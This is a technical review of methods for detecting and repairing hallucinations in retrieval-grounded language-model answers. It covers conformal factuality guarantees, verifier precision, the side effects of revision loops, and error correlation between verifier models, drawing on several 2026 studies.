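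An average that includes blank answers can hide poor results in the answers people see. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, an older model, reached 96.4% on Natural Questions with a 95% target. Only 9.7% of its answers had any content left, and 28% of those contained an unsupported claim. A user who read "95% reliable" on one of these answers would be badly misled, even though the guarantee still holds.

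The labels are also a weak point because, in both studies, the model that wrote the answers labelled the claims. Jin and colleagues found models unusually likely to accept their own errors, and any such leniency would affect both the threshold and the reported results. Human labellers can make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less likely to match the generator's.

The guarantee also requires new answers to resemble the labelled ones. When Chen and colleagues set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics. In another test, they replaced some correct claims with false ones that a model rated as something it might have written. The share of error-free answers fell sharply as the number of planted errors grew. Planting enough errors in the labelled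 answers as well brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers blank. A museum that changes its generator, or starts receiving new kinds of questions, would need to label a new set of answers.

### Errors that escape the signals

Different errors leave different traces, so the choice of signal affects which ones a system can find. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, divide hallucinations into four types:

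- In a *knowledge deficit*, the model lacks the fact and chooses among several possibilities, so its answers tend to vary.
- With *wrong knowledge*, it has learned something false and may repeat it confidently every time.
- In *context distraction*, it knows the answer, but something in the prompt pulls it towards another one.
- In *unstable inference*, small differences between attempts lead its reasoning to different answers.

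Tong and colleagues illustrate distraction with a question about which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with a group called the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it linked his name more strongly with the record label. To detect such errors, they remove the most influential phrase from the question and measure how the model's preference changes. If the model was distracted, it may now prefer the right answer.

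They compared this method with others on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, using AUROC scores. ScientistQA asks the model to choose between two scientists, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and DROP often requires counting or arithmetic from a passage.

| Signal | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing phrases | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Activation probe (SAPLMA) | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
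| SelfCheckGPT | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| MiniCheck verifier | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

MiniCheck was almost perfect on ScientistQA, where it had the scientists' full profiles, and close to chance on GSM8K and DROP. A verifier that looks for a supporting statement may find none when the answer is a sum that the passage never states. A grounded system that answers questions about financial tables could fail in the same way.

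The four types only partly explain these scores. Semantic entropy did much better on TriviaQA than on GSM8K. It should have done worse, because wrong knowledge accounted for 48% of the errors on TriviaQA and 7% on GSM8K. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy both compare repeated answers, yet their scores were 29 points apart on GSM8K, so the details of a method can matter as much as the type of error. Tong and colleagues also assigned the types after the fact, with rules that differed between sets of questions. The types are a useful list of what can go wrong but don't reliably indicate which detector will work.

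There is more direct evidence that consistent errors escape sampling. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question from seven datasets. Among questions that led to hallucinations, the share whose answers were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% to 99%. Semantic entropy is zero in those cases, so it indicates no doubt. Word probabilities caught some of the errors, but 21% to 56% of these same-meaning cases looked more confident than the typical case without a hallucination.

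The 99% figure comes from summaries of invented financial texts with confusing names and numbers, which makes it the most relevant to grounded generation. It probably overstates how often the summaries agreed. The system grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, and two summaries of the same text can meet that threshold even if one contains a wrong figure. With GPT-5.4, ordinary semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49 on these summaries. A version that used the degree of similarity instead of groups reached 0.75, so the samples did differ in informative ways that the grouping had hidden.

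Disagreement can also be a false alarm. For example, the accepted answers to a question about how many people sit on a criminal trial jury included 6 and 12, because the number depends on the place. A model that gives different answers to this question may be right each time.

Combining signals helped but did not solve the problem. Pawar and colleagues trained classifiers on both meaning and word probabilities. The best classifier was within 0.05 of the highest AUROC in 20 of 26 comparisons, but it had or tied for the highest score in only 11. These classifiers also needed labelled hallucinations from the same kind of task.

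### Three kinds of doubt

Even a good confidence score can be a good answer to the wrong question. A grounded system can be unsure whether the source contains a claim, whether the source is right, or whether the search found the right source. Each of these has a different remedy:

| Doubt | Lighthouse example | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source say this? | The draft welcomes all dogs, but the leaflet allows only assistance dogs | Comparing the claim with the passage |
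| Is the source right? | The leaflet gives 1871 as the opening year, but the builder's records give 1872 | A second, independent source |
| Is this the right source? | The winter hours come from last year's leaflet | Checking dates, or searching again |

A support score covers only the first of these doubts, and repeated sampling can miss all three.

Fadeeva and colleagues separate support from truth in a method called FRANQ. They write the probability that a claim is true as

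P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

The probabilities in this example are invented. The claim of a 10 o'clock opening has a 98% chance of being supported by the leaflet in the prompt. If leaflets go out of date often enough that a supported claim about hours is true 70% of the time, and an unsupported one 20% of the time, its chance of being true is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.2, or about 69%. The claim "Parking is free" has a 5% chance of being supported. If it would be true 90% of the time when supported and 50% when not, its chance of being true is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5, or 52%. The two claims are 93 percentage points apart in their chance of being supported, but only 17 points apart in their chance of being true.

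In longer answers, FRANQ estimates support with a small verifier model. For the "true if supported" part, it uses the probability the generator gave the claim with the passages in its prompt. For the "true if unsupported" part, it removes the passages and measures the probability again, which shows how likely the claim is based only on what the model learned in training. It then calibrates these two probabilities separately on claims labelled for both support and truth. Fadeeva and colleagues report that FRANQ found factual errors more accurately than existing methods across several models and tasks.

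The estimate for supported claims is the weak part. It can reveal that the generator was unsure how to apply a passage to the question, for example when the passage mentions several people. But as Fadeeva and colleagues note, models become more confident in statements that appear in the retrieved text, whether or not they are correct. The probability of "10" will therefore be high if last year's leaflet is in the prompt. If leaflets are often out of date, calibration can lower all such scores, but it cannot identify which leaflets are outdated.

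Agentic search can make a wrong source harder to notice. In the agentic system that Rehman and Yeh tested, a passage found through a follow-up search keeps its similarity to the query the model wrote, rather than to the user's question. Suppose the agent searches for "lighthouse winter timetable" and finds last year's leaflet. A claim that matches the leaflet scores well because the leaflet matches the query, although nothing has tested whether the leaflet applies to this winter. The fact that the agent stopped searching isn't evidence that the leaflet applies, because the agent may have reached its limit.

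Unlike a single percentage, wording that names last year's leaflet can show the visitor which of these doubts applies, but it helps only if the visitor notices it and acts on it.

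## How accurate verifiers are and what revision does to the text

Most tests of revision loops count a claim as an error only if the verifier rejects it. By that measure, the final lighthouse answer has no errors, even though it brings the visitor an hour early. Finding out how often verifiers are right requires comparing their verdicts with human judgement, which two studies from 2026 did on a large scale.

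### An audit of 606 rejections

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a loop on 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 asked for specific facts, such as the threshold for a treatment. The loop had five steps:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote six or seven sentences from memory, with instructions not to hedge.
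2. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims.
3. A search fetched five guideline passages for each general medical claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it unverifiable.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the loop checked the new version. It could do this up to three times.

The researchers tried four versions of the search and ran each one three times on every question, which made 1,920 runs. In the first round of checking, the verifier rejected 606 claims. Masimov and colleagues audited all of them by hand, and a practising doctor confirmed the ones they classed as hallucinations:

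| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A hallucination that contradicts the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| Consistent with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guideline | 50 | 8% |
| Taken from a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Between 45% and 51% of the verifier's rejections were real hallucinations, depending on the search. Counting every rejection as a hallucination would therefore roughly double the number it correctly identified. The best version searched only the guideline section the question came from, and a real system would know that section only if the user supplied it.

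The number of false alarms among the other rejections depends partly on whether claims are judged by support or by truth. The 235 claims in the second row agreed with the guideline, so the verifier was wrong to reject them by its own standard. The 50 claims in the third row lacked support but were true. The two standards can give very different results. Across 18 configurations of agents answering financial questions in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), between 43% and 91% of the claims that the agents' own records did not support proved correct against outside sources.

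Some verifiers are more precise. *GANDR* (2026) describes a checker for legal answers. Two annotators with legal training judged 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts, and about 80% of the claims it had flagged needed attention. Its recall is probably lower in ordinary use than the reported 87.5%, because the sample had equal numbers of each of the checker's four verdicts. Only a quarter of the sample therefore consisted of accepted claims, where missed errors would be.

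Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge the rejected claims from the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 hallucinations but also rejected 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected by mistake. If the loop had acted only when both models rejected a claim, 61% of its 383 rejections would have been right, and it would have let through 50 hallucinations that GPT-4.1-mini had caught.

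Recall is harder to judge from this study because many of the 606 rejections repeated the same claims, and only 59 of the 284 hallucinations were distinct. A single run caught 36% to 41% of those 59, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Since a run costs only a few cents, Masimov and colleagues recommend running the system three times where recall matters.

However, each run began with a new draft. A run may not have caught a hallucination because its draft did not contain it, so the low figure does not measure the verifier alone. Three runs may also find more errors across three drafts without finding many more in the draft the user reads. Checking a single draft three times would have been a better test. The list of 59 is also incomplete, because it contains only hallucinations that at least one run caught.

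### What the rewriter did with the verdicts

The loops converged, meaning that they ended with no rejected claims, in 85% to 95% of cases. Masimov and colleagues then traced what had happened to each distinct claim:

| Outcome | 59 hallucinations | 75 correct claims rejected by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the end | 38 | 18 |
| Narrowed to a weaker claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
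| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still rejected at the limit | 6 | 8 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The loop corrected 64% of the hallucinations, but it also made 20% of the wrongly rejected claims false. If the verifier rejects a correct threshold, the rewriter can pass the check only by changing the number or making the sentence vaguer. The rewriting prompt included each rejected claim and the verifier's one-sentence reason, but not the guideline passage, so the rewriter, GPT-5.4, had little means of detecting a wrong rejection.

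Models repaired errors better when the checker supplied the right answer. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), Polat, Kurban and colleagues used a program to compare values in a model's answer with scientific databases. When the program found a wrong value, it gave the model the database value. The models then fixed 80% to 97% of the flagged errors. Finding the errors was harder. The program caught 82% of wrong molecular formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies (the energy involved in forming a compound from its elements).

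Polat and colleagues then added a second detector, which looked for disagreement between repeated answers. It raised the share of wrong formation energies caught to about 94%, but accuracy did not improve. The detector could not supply correct values, and it also flagged most of one model's right answers. Only 46% of the values that the models regenerated after a flag were correct.

In the cardiology test, the verifier still rejected 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had been correct all along and 49 were errors. Of the 49 errors, the loop had failed to fix 26 and had introduced 17 (35%) through its corrections. Three more came from other versions of a guideline, and three were new.

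### The errors the verifier accepted

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the loop reduced hallucinated content by roughly an order of magnitude, leaving genuine errors in 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%). But this compares 284 claims with 32 answers. The number of hallucinated claims fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

The larger problem is that the 1.7% includes only claims that the verifier was still rejecting when the loop ended. If the verifier accepted a wrong claim, or if the rewriter added an error that then passed, the answer counted as clean.

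The study contains a better estimate. GPT-5.4 judged 300 of the accepted claims and disputed 11. The doctor then reviewed those 11 and 89 of the others without seeing any verdicts. Three of the disputed claims were wrong, as were two of the 89. Weighting each group by its share of the 300 gives

(11/300) × (3/11) + (289/300) × (2/89) ≈ 1.0% + 2.2% = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 6.7%. An error rate of 3.2% across all 14,274 accepted claims would mean about 452 errors, or roughly one for every four answers. If those errors were spread at random, about a fifth of the answers would contain at least one, far more than 1.7%.

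These figures also change the estimate of how much the loop reduced errors. Before revision, the verifier had caught 284 errors and accepted about 452, so it had found about 39% of the total. If all the accepted errors stayed in the text, the total fell from 736 to 501, or by about a third. At the two ends of the confidence interval, the reduction would be 62% or 19%. The loop was useful, but even a 62% reduction is well short of a tenfold one.

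The estimate is based on one doctor's review, which found five errors. Two were the same mistake about a heart rate (175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170). None was an outright invention, and most were small changes to a number or to the strength of a recommendation, though in medicine a small change can alter a treatment. The doctor reviewed only claims that the verifier had labeled supported, not those it had labeled unverifiable, which also stayed in the answers.

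Verifiers often fail to notice when evidence is missing. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested seven models on claims about court decisions and found that they were worse at noticing claims absent from a decision than claims the decision contradicted. GLM-4.7 wrongly accepted 1.2% of contradicted claims and 9.6% of absent ones. The erroneous claim "Parking is free" is likewise absent from its source rather than contradicted by it.

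Masimov and colleagues also left the cardiology drafts ungrounded so that hallucinations would occur naturally. The verifier therefore had evidence that the generator lacked, the kind of comparison that Kamoi and colleagues criticise. The study did not test a simpler system that gave GPT-5.4 the passages first. With grounded drafts, the loop would have had fewer errors to correct but just as many chances to damage correct claims.

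### Deleting, quoting or rewriting

The second study, *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), started with grounded drafts from RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. A trained detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as containing a hallucination. The researchers split these into 7,926 claims, and an open model, Qwen-2.5-32B, gave each claim a support score. Claims that scored below 0.5 went to repair.

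One study compared three kinds of repair. One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible prison term but not the date of the arrest.

| Repair | What replaced the claim |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Quote the source | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." |
| Rewrite | "She could face 15 years in prison." |

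Deleting the claim removed a correct fact along with the unsupported one, while the other two repairs kept the correct fact. But quoting could fail badly, as in a restaurant description where it replaced a claim about the ambience with a sentence that called the menu "too scattered and overwhelming".

If a quotation or a rewrite failed a further check, the system fell back on a simpler repair or deleted the claim. Deletion kept 62% of the claims, quoting 72% and rewriting 79%. Three models then judged whether each complete answer contained a hallucination:

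| Judge | Original answers | After deleting | After quoting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the repairs in the same order, but their estimates of the benefit differed. Deletion removed 39 points according to Qwen, 26 according to Llama and 4 according to Gemma. Qwen was also the verifier model, and its estimate was the largest, as one would expect if it flagged the same claims in both roles.

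The judges also flagged too many hallucinations. Human annotators marked 81% of the original answers as containing one. Of the 176 answers they marked as clean, Qwen rated 26% as clean, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore trust the order more than any of the percentages.

Even the order may partly reflect length, because a shorter answer gives a judge less to object to. A comparison that deleted the same number of claims at random would have shown how much of the improvement came from choosing the right claims to delete. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired answers were still complete or useful, and their count of retained text includes the misplaced sentence about the menu.

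Other studies' results also depend on the judge. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, used two verifiers to check the same 2,000 claims. MiniCheck found 28.8% of them unsupported and a language model found 11.0%, but only 8.7% failed both checks. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) re-ran five methods of training models to be more factual. Changing the judge or the source of evidence changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

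### Fewer errors, more false alarms

The Leiden data show why a verifier that works acceptably on weak drafts can do harm on strong ones. The researchers could match 6,921 of the claims with the human markings. Of these, 1,206 were bad, and the verifier rejected 1,035 of them, so its recall was 85.8%. It also rejected 1,549 of the 5,715 good claims, a false alarm rate of 27.1%. Let h be the share of claims that are bad, r the recall and f the false alarm rate. Precision is then

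rh / (rh + f(1 − h))

In this sample h was 17.4%, and precision was 40%. The sample came from answers that a detector had already flagged, so ordinary answers would contain fewer bad claims. The table keeps r and f fixed and changes only h:

| Bad claims per 1,000 | Bad claims rejected | Good claims rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 150 | 224 | 40% |
| 50 | 43 | 257 | 14% |
| 20 | 17 | 266 | 6% |

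When the generator improves and the verifier stays the same, the verifier has fewer errors to catch and more good claims to reject. If 2% of claims are bad, the verifier sends 15 or 16 good claims to repair for every bad one. This effect already appeared in the Leiden test, where the system edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. When the system revised by deletion, each edited answer lost an average of 2.7 claims. The annotators may have missed some errors, but probably not in most of the answers they marked as clean.

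A lower threshold would not solve this. If the verifier rejected only claims that scored below 0.1, its false alarm rate would fall to 19% and its recall to 79%, and precision at 2% bad claims would still be under 8%. For half of its rejections to be right, with recall unchanged, the false alarm rate would have to be below 1.8%. The calculation assumes the remaining errors are as easy to catch as the old ones. Song and colleagues found that a stronger generator's errors were harder to detect, which would lower precision further.

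The cardiology verifier had similar precision for a different reason. On the estimates above, about 5% of the claims it ruled on were bad, and it wrongly rejected only about 2% of the good ones. But good claims were so common that these mistakes made up more than half of its rejections. It was also much more lenient than the Leiden verifier and missed around 60% of the errors.

False alarms do the most damage when the rewriter acts on them. Polat and colleagues give a formula for the share of claims that are wrong after a round of correction. With p for the share of caught errors that the rewriter fixes, and d for the share of wrongly rejected claims that it makes false, the new error rate is

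h(1 − rp) + (1 − h)fd

The first term is the errors that remain, and the second is the errors the loop adds. For molecular formulas, where false alarms did almost no damage, the measured values were h = 22%, r = 82% and p = 97%. The formula gives an error rate of 4.5%, and the observed rate was 4%.

An illustrative loop could combine the Leiden verifier's recall and false alarm rate with the cardiology rewriter's record of fixing 64% of hallucinations and spoiling 20% of correct claims. One round would reduce an initial error rate of 17.4% of claims to about 12%, but would raise an initial rate of 2% to about 6%. The break-even point is near 9%. Any loop whose false alarms damage the text has a break-even point, but a real system's would differ from this one because the two studies used different models and texts.

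Some false alarms come from the reference, not the model that reads it. In one of Polat and colleagues' tests, a simple check flagged 116 errors in band gaps, which affect how materials conduct electricity. In 107 of these cases, the model had given a correct experimental value, but the database contained calculated values, which are usually lower. In a test on physical constants, the loop changed a few correct answers from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 to wrong ones. The numbers were too small to be statistically significant, and the damage disappeared when the researchers corrected an outdated reference value.

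Good verifiers can avoid most of this harm. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, had experts compare 1,161 real peer reviews with the papers under review, and the experts found 20 hallucinations by the human reviewers. With errors this rare, two models did very differently:

| Verifier | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 | 85% |
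| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 of 20 | 376 | 5% |

GPT-OSS-120B had better recall but would have sent a third of the sound reviews for correction. The test included only 20 errors, all made by people, so it is weak evidence of how many of a language model's mistakes Opus 4.7 would catch. Opus 4.7's false alarm rate of 0.3% is much more reliable because it is based on more than a thousand reviews.

That rate does not carry over to other tasks. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well models judge whether the details of academic references are correct. Working from memory, Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 15% of valid references. If 2% of references were bad, even the most precise independent verifier would be right in only about 16% of its rejections. Rewording the prompt changed a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Access to databases made Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 3.4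 times as likely to raise a false alarm, because it tended to treat a reference's absence from one database as proof that it was invented.

### Why convergence is not correctness

Suppose the verifier checks the claim "Winter hours are 10 to 3" against the lighthouse's leaflet for this year and rejects it. The rewriter may correct the hours to "11 to 3". It may instead weaken the claim to "The lighthouse opens on some winter days", which is true but doesn't help anyone plan a visit. Or it may write "10.30 to 3", which is still wrong, and the verifier may miss the error this time. The loop would stop in all three cases, and its log would look the same.

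In the cardiology test, revision narrowed 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source. Weakening a correct claim is safer than adding an error, but a measure that counts only hallucinations would score it as a complete success.

Repeated checking also gives a bad claim more chances to pass. The Leiden verifier accepted 14.2% of bad claims. If a rewriter reworded a bad claim three times without fixing it, and each check were independent, the chance that at least one of the four versions would pass is about 46% (1 − 0.858⁴). Checks of similar sentences are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still higher than for a single check.

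A loop can also approve every claim in an answer to a question that should not have been answered as asked. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-stage system. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, first answers from memory and scores its own claims. If the score is too low, the system searches trusted sources and then the open web, filters the results, and writes a new answer. Finally, it checks each claim in that answer against the evidence and returns an apology if too few are supported.

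The test used 650 questions, but 64 produced no answer because the search service reached its limit. A larger model rated the system's answer above the small model's unaided one in 50% to 84% of the remaining cases, depending on the set of questions. It rated the unaided answer higher in 65 cases, about 14 of which involved a false premise. For example, when asked about Lionel Messi winning a second World Cup, the system found reports of Argentina's 2022 victory, which was his first, and wrongly confirmed a second win.

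The evidence about 2022 was real, but the mistake was in the question. A verifier that looks for evidence on each claim can find plenty about the right person and event without catching the mistake. The same could happen if a visitor asked when the lighthouse's lift opens. The leaflet fully supports the answer "The lighthouse opens at 11", but that answer leaves the visitor believing that there is a lift.

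Haque and colleagues propose checking whether a question is answerable before the search begins. This check would also raise false alarms. *IRB* (2026) reports that all the models it tested had trouble identifying false premises. Llama-4-Scout and DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do better only because they tended to call any question a false-premise question. Since most real questions have no false premise, a check that behaved like these two models would mainly turn away good questions.

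Verifiers can also fail by checking the wrong claims. Polat and colleagues gave four models 52 tasks, such as calculating a compound's molar mass from its formula, in which the answer depended on a fact the program could verify. Correcting the facts did not improve the final answers, which were right 83% of the time before and 80% after. In an audit of 205 flagged claims, 203 had no bearing on the answer. When the program also checked the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%, though most of the gain came from one model.

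### What would settle the question

Both existing studies have important gaps. The cardiology drafts had no sources, and the Leiden study had no human judgements of the repaired text. Both also used verifiers much weaker than the best current models, and the results for Opus 4.7 suggest that a stronger verifier could change the outcome.

A decisive test would start with drafts that a current model had written from the sources, with errors as rare as they are in ordinary use. It would compare four treatments of each draft: leaving it alone, running the loop on it, using the same amount of computation as the loop to write a new draft from the same evidence, and deleting as many claims as the loop did, but at random. If the loop did no better than the new draft, the checking would not be worth the computation.

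People who did not know which treatment an answer had received would judge its claims, including a random sample of those the verifier had accepted. If about 2% of accepted claims are wrong, the sample would need roughly 750 claims to measure that rate to within one percentage point, and more if errors cluster in certain answers.

Evaluations of revision should report errors fixed, errors added and correct content lost separately, in line with the recommendations of *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey by Mulakkayala and colleagues. The survey also recommends having several annotators rate completeness, helpfulness and fluency, because a system can always lower its hallucination rate by deleting enough of an answer.

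The computation would be cheap. The whole cardiology study, including its 1,920 runs and second judge, cost $51.82 in model fees. Most of the expense would be the time of people who know the subject well enough to notice errors such as 175 in place of 170.

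## Whether a second model makes different mistakes

Many systems use a different model as the verifier because their developers hope it will reject false claims that the generator would accept. But if both models learned in training that the lighthouse opens at 10 o'clock, which is its old opening time, both will accept that time and the loop will leave it in the answer. This is false agreement, in which two models accept the same false claim. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes mistakes on different claims than the generator does.

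### How often two models share an error

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate of false agreement as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that the two models accept. Their product is the rate at which both models would accept the same false claim if the models' errors were independent. The second term is the extra overlap, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and positive when the models tend to fail on the same claims. The square roots are the standard deviations of the two sets of errors, which convert the correlation into a share of claims.

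Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, both models accept the same false claim 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.218, or about 2.2%, of the time. The last column of the table shows how many of the better model's errors the weaker model catches by rejecting the claim.

| Correlation | False agreement | Better model's errors exposed |
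|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum for these rates) | 5% | 0% |

Suppose the generator accepts 10% of false claims, the verifier accepts 5%, and the drafts contain the false claims that the generator would accept. If the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.26, they both accept the same 2.2% of false claims. The verifier therefore accepts 22% of the false claims in the drafts (2.2/10).

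Independence can matter more than accuracy. If a second model accepted 30% of false claims but erred independently of the 5% model, both would accept the same false claim 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the more accurate but correlated model.

### Models from different families

Developers often look for a second model whose mistakes are independent of the first's by choosing one from another family, meaning a different developer or product line. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and also trained probes on its activations. They used the probes to compare families.

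With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models came from the same family was a poor guide to how many errors they shared.

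The formula explains most of this. About half of the false agreement came from the first term, p₁p₂, which does not depend on correlation. Two of the families also had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average, which made the mixed pairs look worse. When Gorbett and colleagues left out those two families, mixing families gave no benefit with one kind of probe and a gain of about one point with the other. That gain was no longer statistically significant among models of similar size.

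These models made many errors, with the probes accepting or rejecting wrongly about 20% of the time. For two verifiers that each accept 5% of false claims, p₁p₂ is 0.25%. Lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut false agreement from about 2.0% to 1.5%, removing about a quarter of the shared errors. Mixing families could therefore matter more for strong verifiers, if it lowers their correlation by as much.

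Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a clearer benefit. They tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, without source documents, and had models judge their own answers and those of other models. They measured the gain from verification as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

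Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family, less when it came from the same family, and least when a model checked its own answers. It also helped less when the two models' answers were more alike. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

The studies' results probably differ partly because the models checked different kinds of claims. Gorbett and colleagues took claims from fixed datasets, whereas the wrong answers in Lu and colleagues' test came from the generator itself. Jin and colleagues likewise found that models were especially likely to accept their own errors. But the gains that Lu and colleagues report may overstate the value of using a verifier from a different family, because a strong model that checks other families is often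 checking weaker models, whose accuracy has more room to rise.

Models from different companies share some errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 models with three Claude models on difficult questions. In an exploratory check, the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers as the GPT models more often than expected by chance.

### What opposite claims reveal

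Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that finds some shared errors without labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and have both models judge the two claims separately.

One pair of contradictory claims is "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The rate at which both models accept a false claim is therefore at least the rate at which this happens.

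The check cannot detect the error when both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are consistent, so they can't be distinguished from correct agreement without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and show that unlabelled verdicts alone are not enough to determine how common it is. In their example, two models accept the same false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs, both models also accept the true claim, so the check proves a false agreement rate of at least 6% but misses the other four errors.

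Using the models' yes-or-no answers, the check found 71% to 98% of false agreements, depending on the dataset. But the models said yes too readily, which made contradictions common, and correcting for this bias lowered the range to 30% to 78%. The check also finds fewer false agreements as models become more consistent. Two careful verifiers with last year's leaflet would accept that the lighthouse opens at 10 and reject that it does not, so the check would find nothing wrong.

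Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that both models accepted. Its AUROC averaged 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets. The detector did no better when it read both models' activations than when it read only one model's. Probes trained to separate true claims from false ones reached 0.90, so a better judge was more useful than a detector for shared errors.

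### How many votes a panel is worth

Some systems use a panel of verifiers and take a majority vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how much independent information such a panel contains with a formula from survey statistics:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are equivalent to nine independent votes if ρ is 0, but to only one if ρ is 1. As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent votes approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.39, no number of similar judges would be equivalent to more than about 2.6.

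Kohli had nine models from seven families read a short premise and decide whether it supported a second statement, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two related datasets, the majority vote did worse than the best model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent models would almost never all be wrong together. Having the models reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

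An "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. Some shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, so ambiguity explains only part of the overlap.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested a larger panel in *SynthAVE*. Seven models from different families judged whether product descriptions supported stated details, such as a laptop stand's colour. Each model used three prompts, which made 21 judges. The average correlation between judges was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

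The Amazon panel beat its best single judge, 95.2% to 92.1%. Three model families with one prompt each averaged 91.8%, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9%, so Scarinci and colleagues recommend dropping prompts before dropping families. However, their reference labels favour the full panel, because the researchers accepted 89% of the labels on the grounds that the panel's majority agreed. An expert reviewed 400 of these labels and overturned 12.

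### Two findings on family diversity

Switching to a new model family helped in the Amazon study but barely reduced false agreement in Gorbett and colleagues' test, largely because the studies used different baselines. Each Amazon family contained a single model, so "within a family" meant the same model with a different prompt. In the other studies, it meant different models from the same family.

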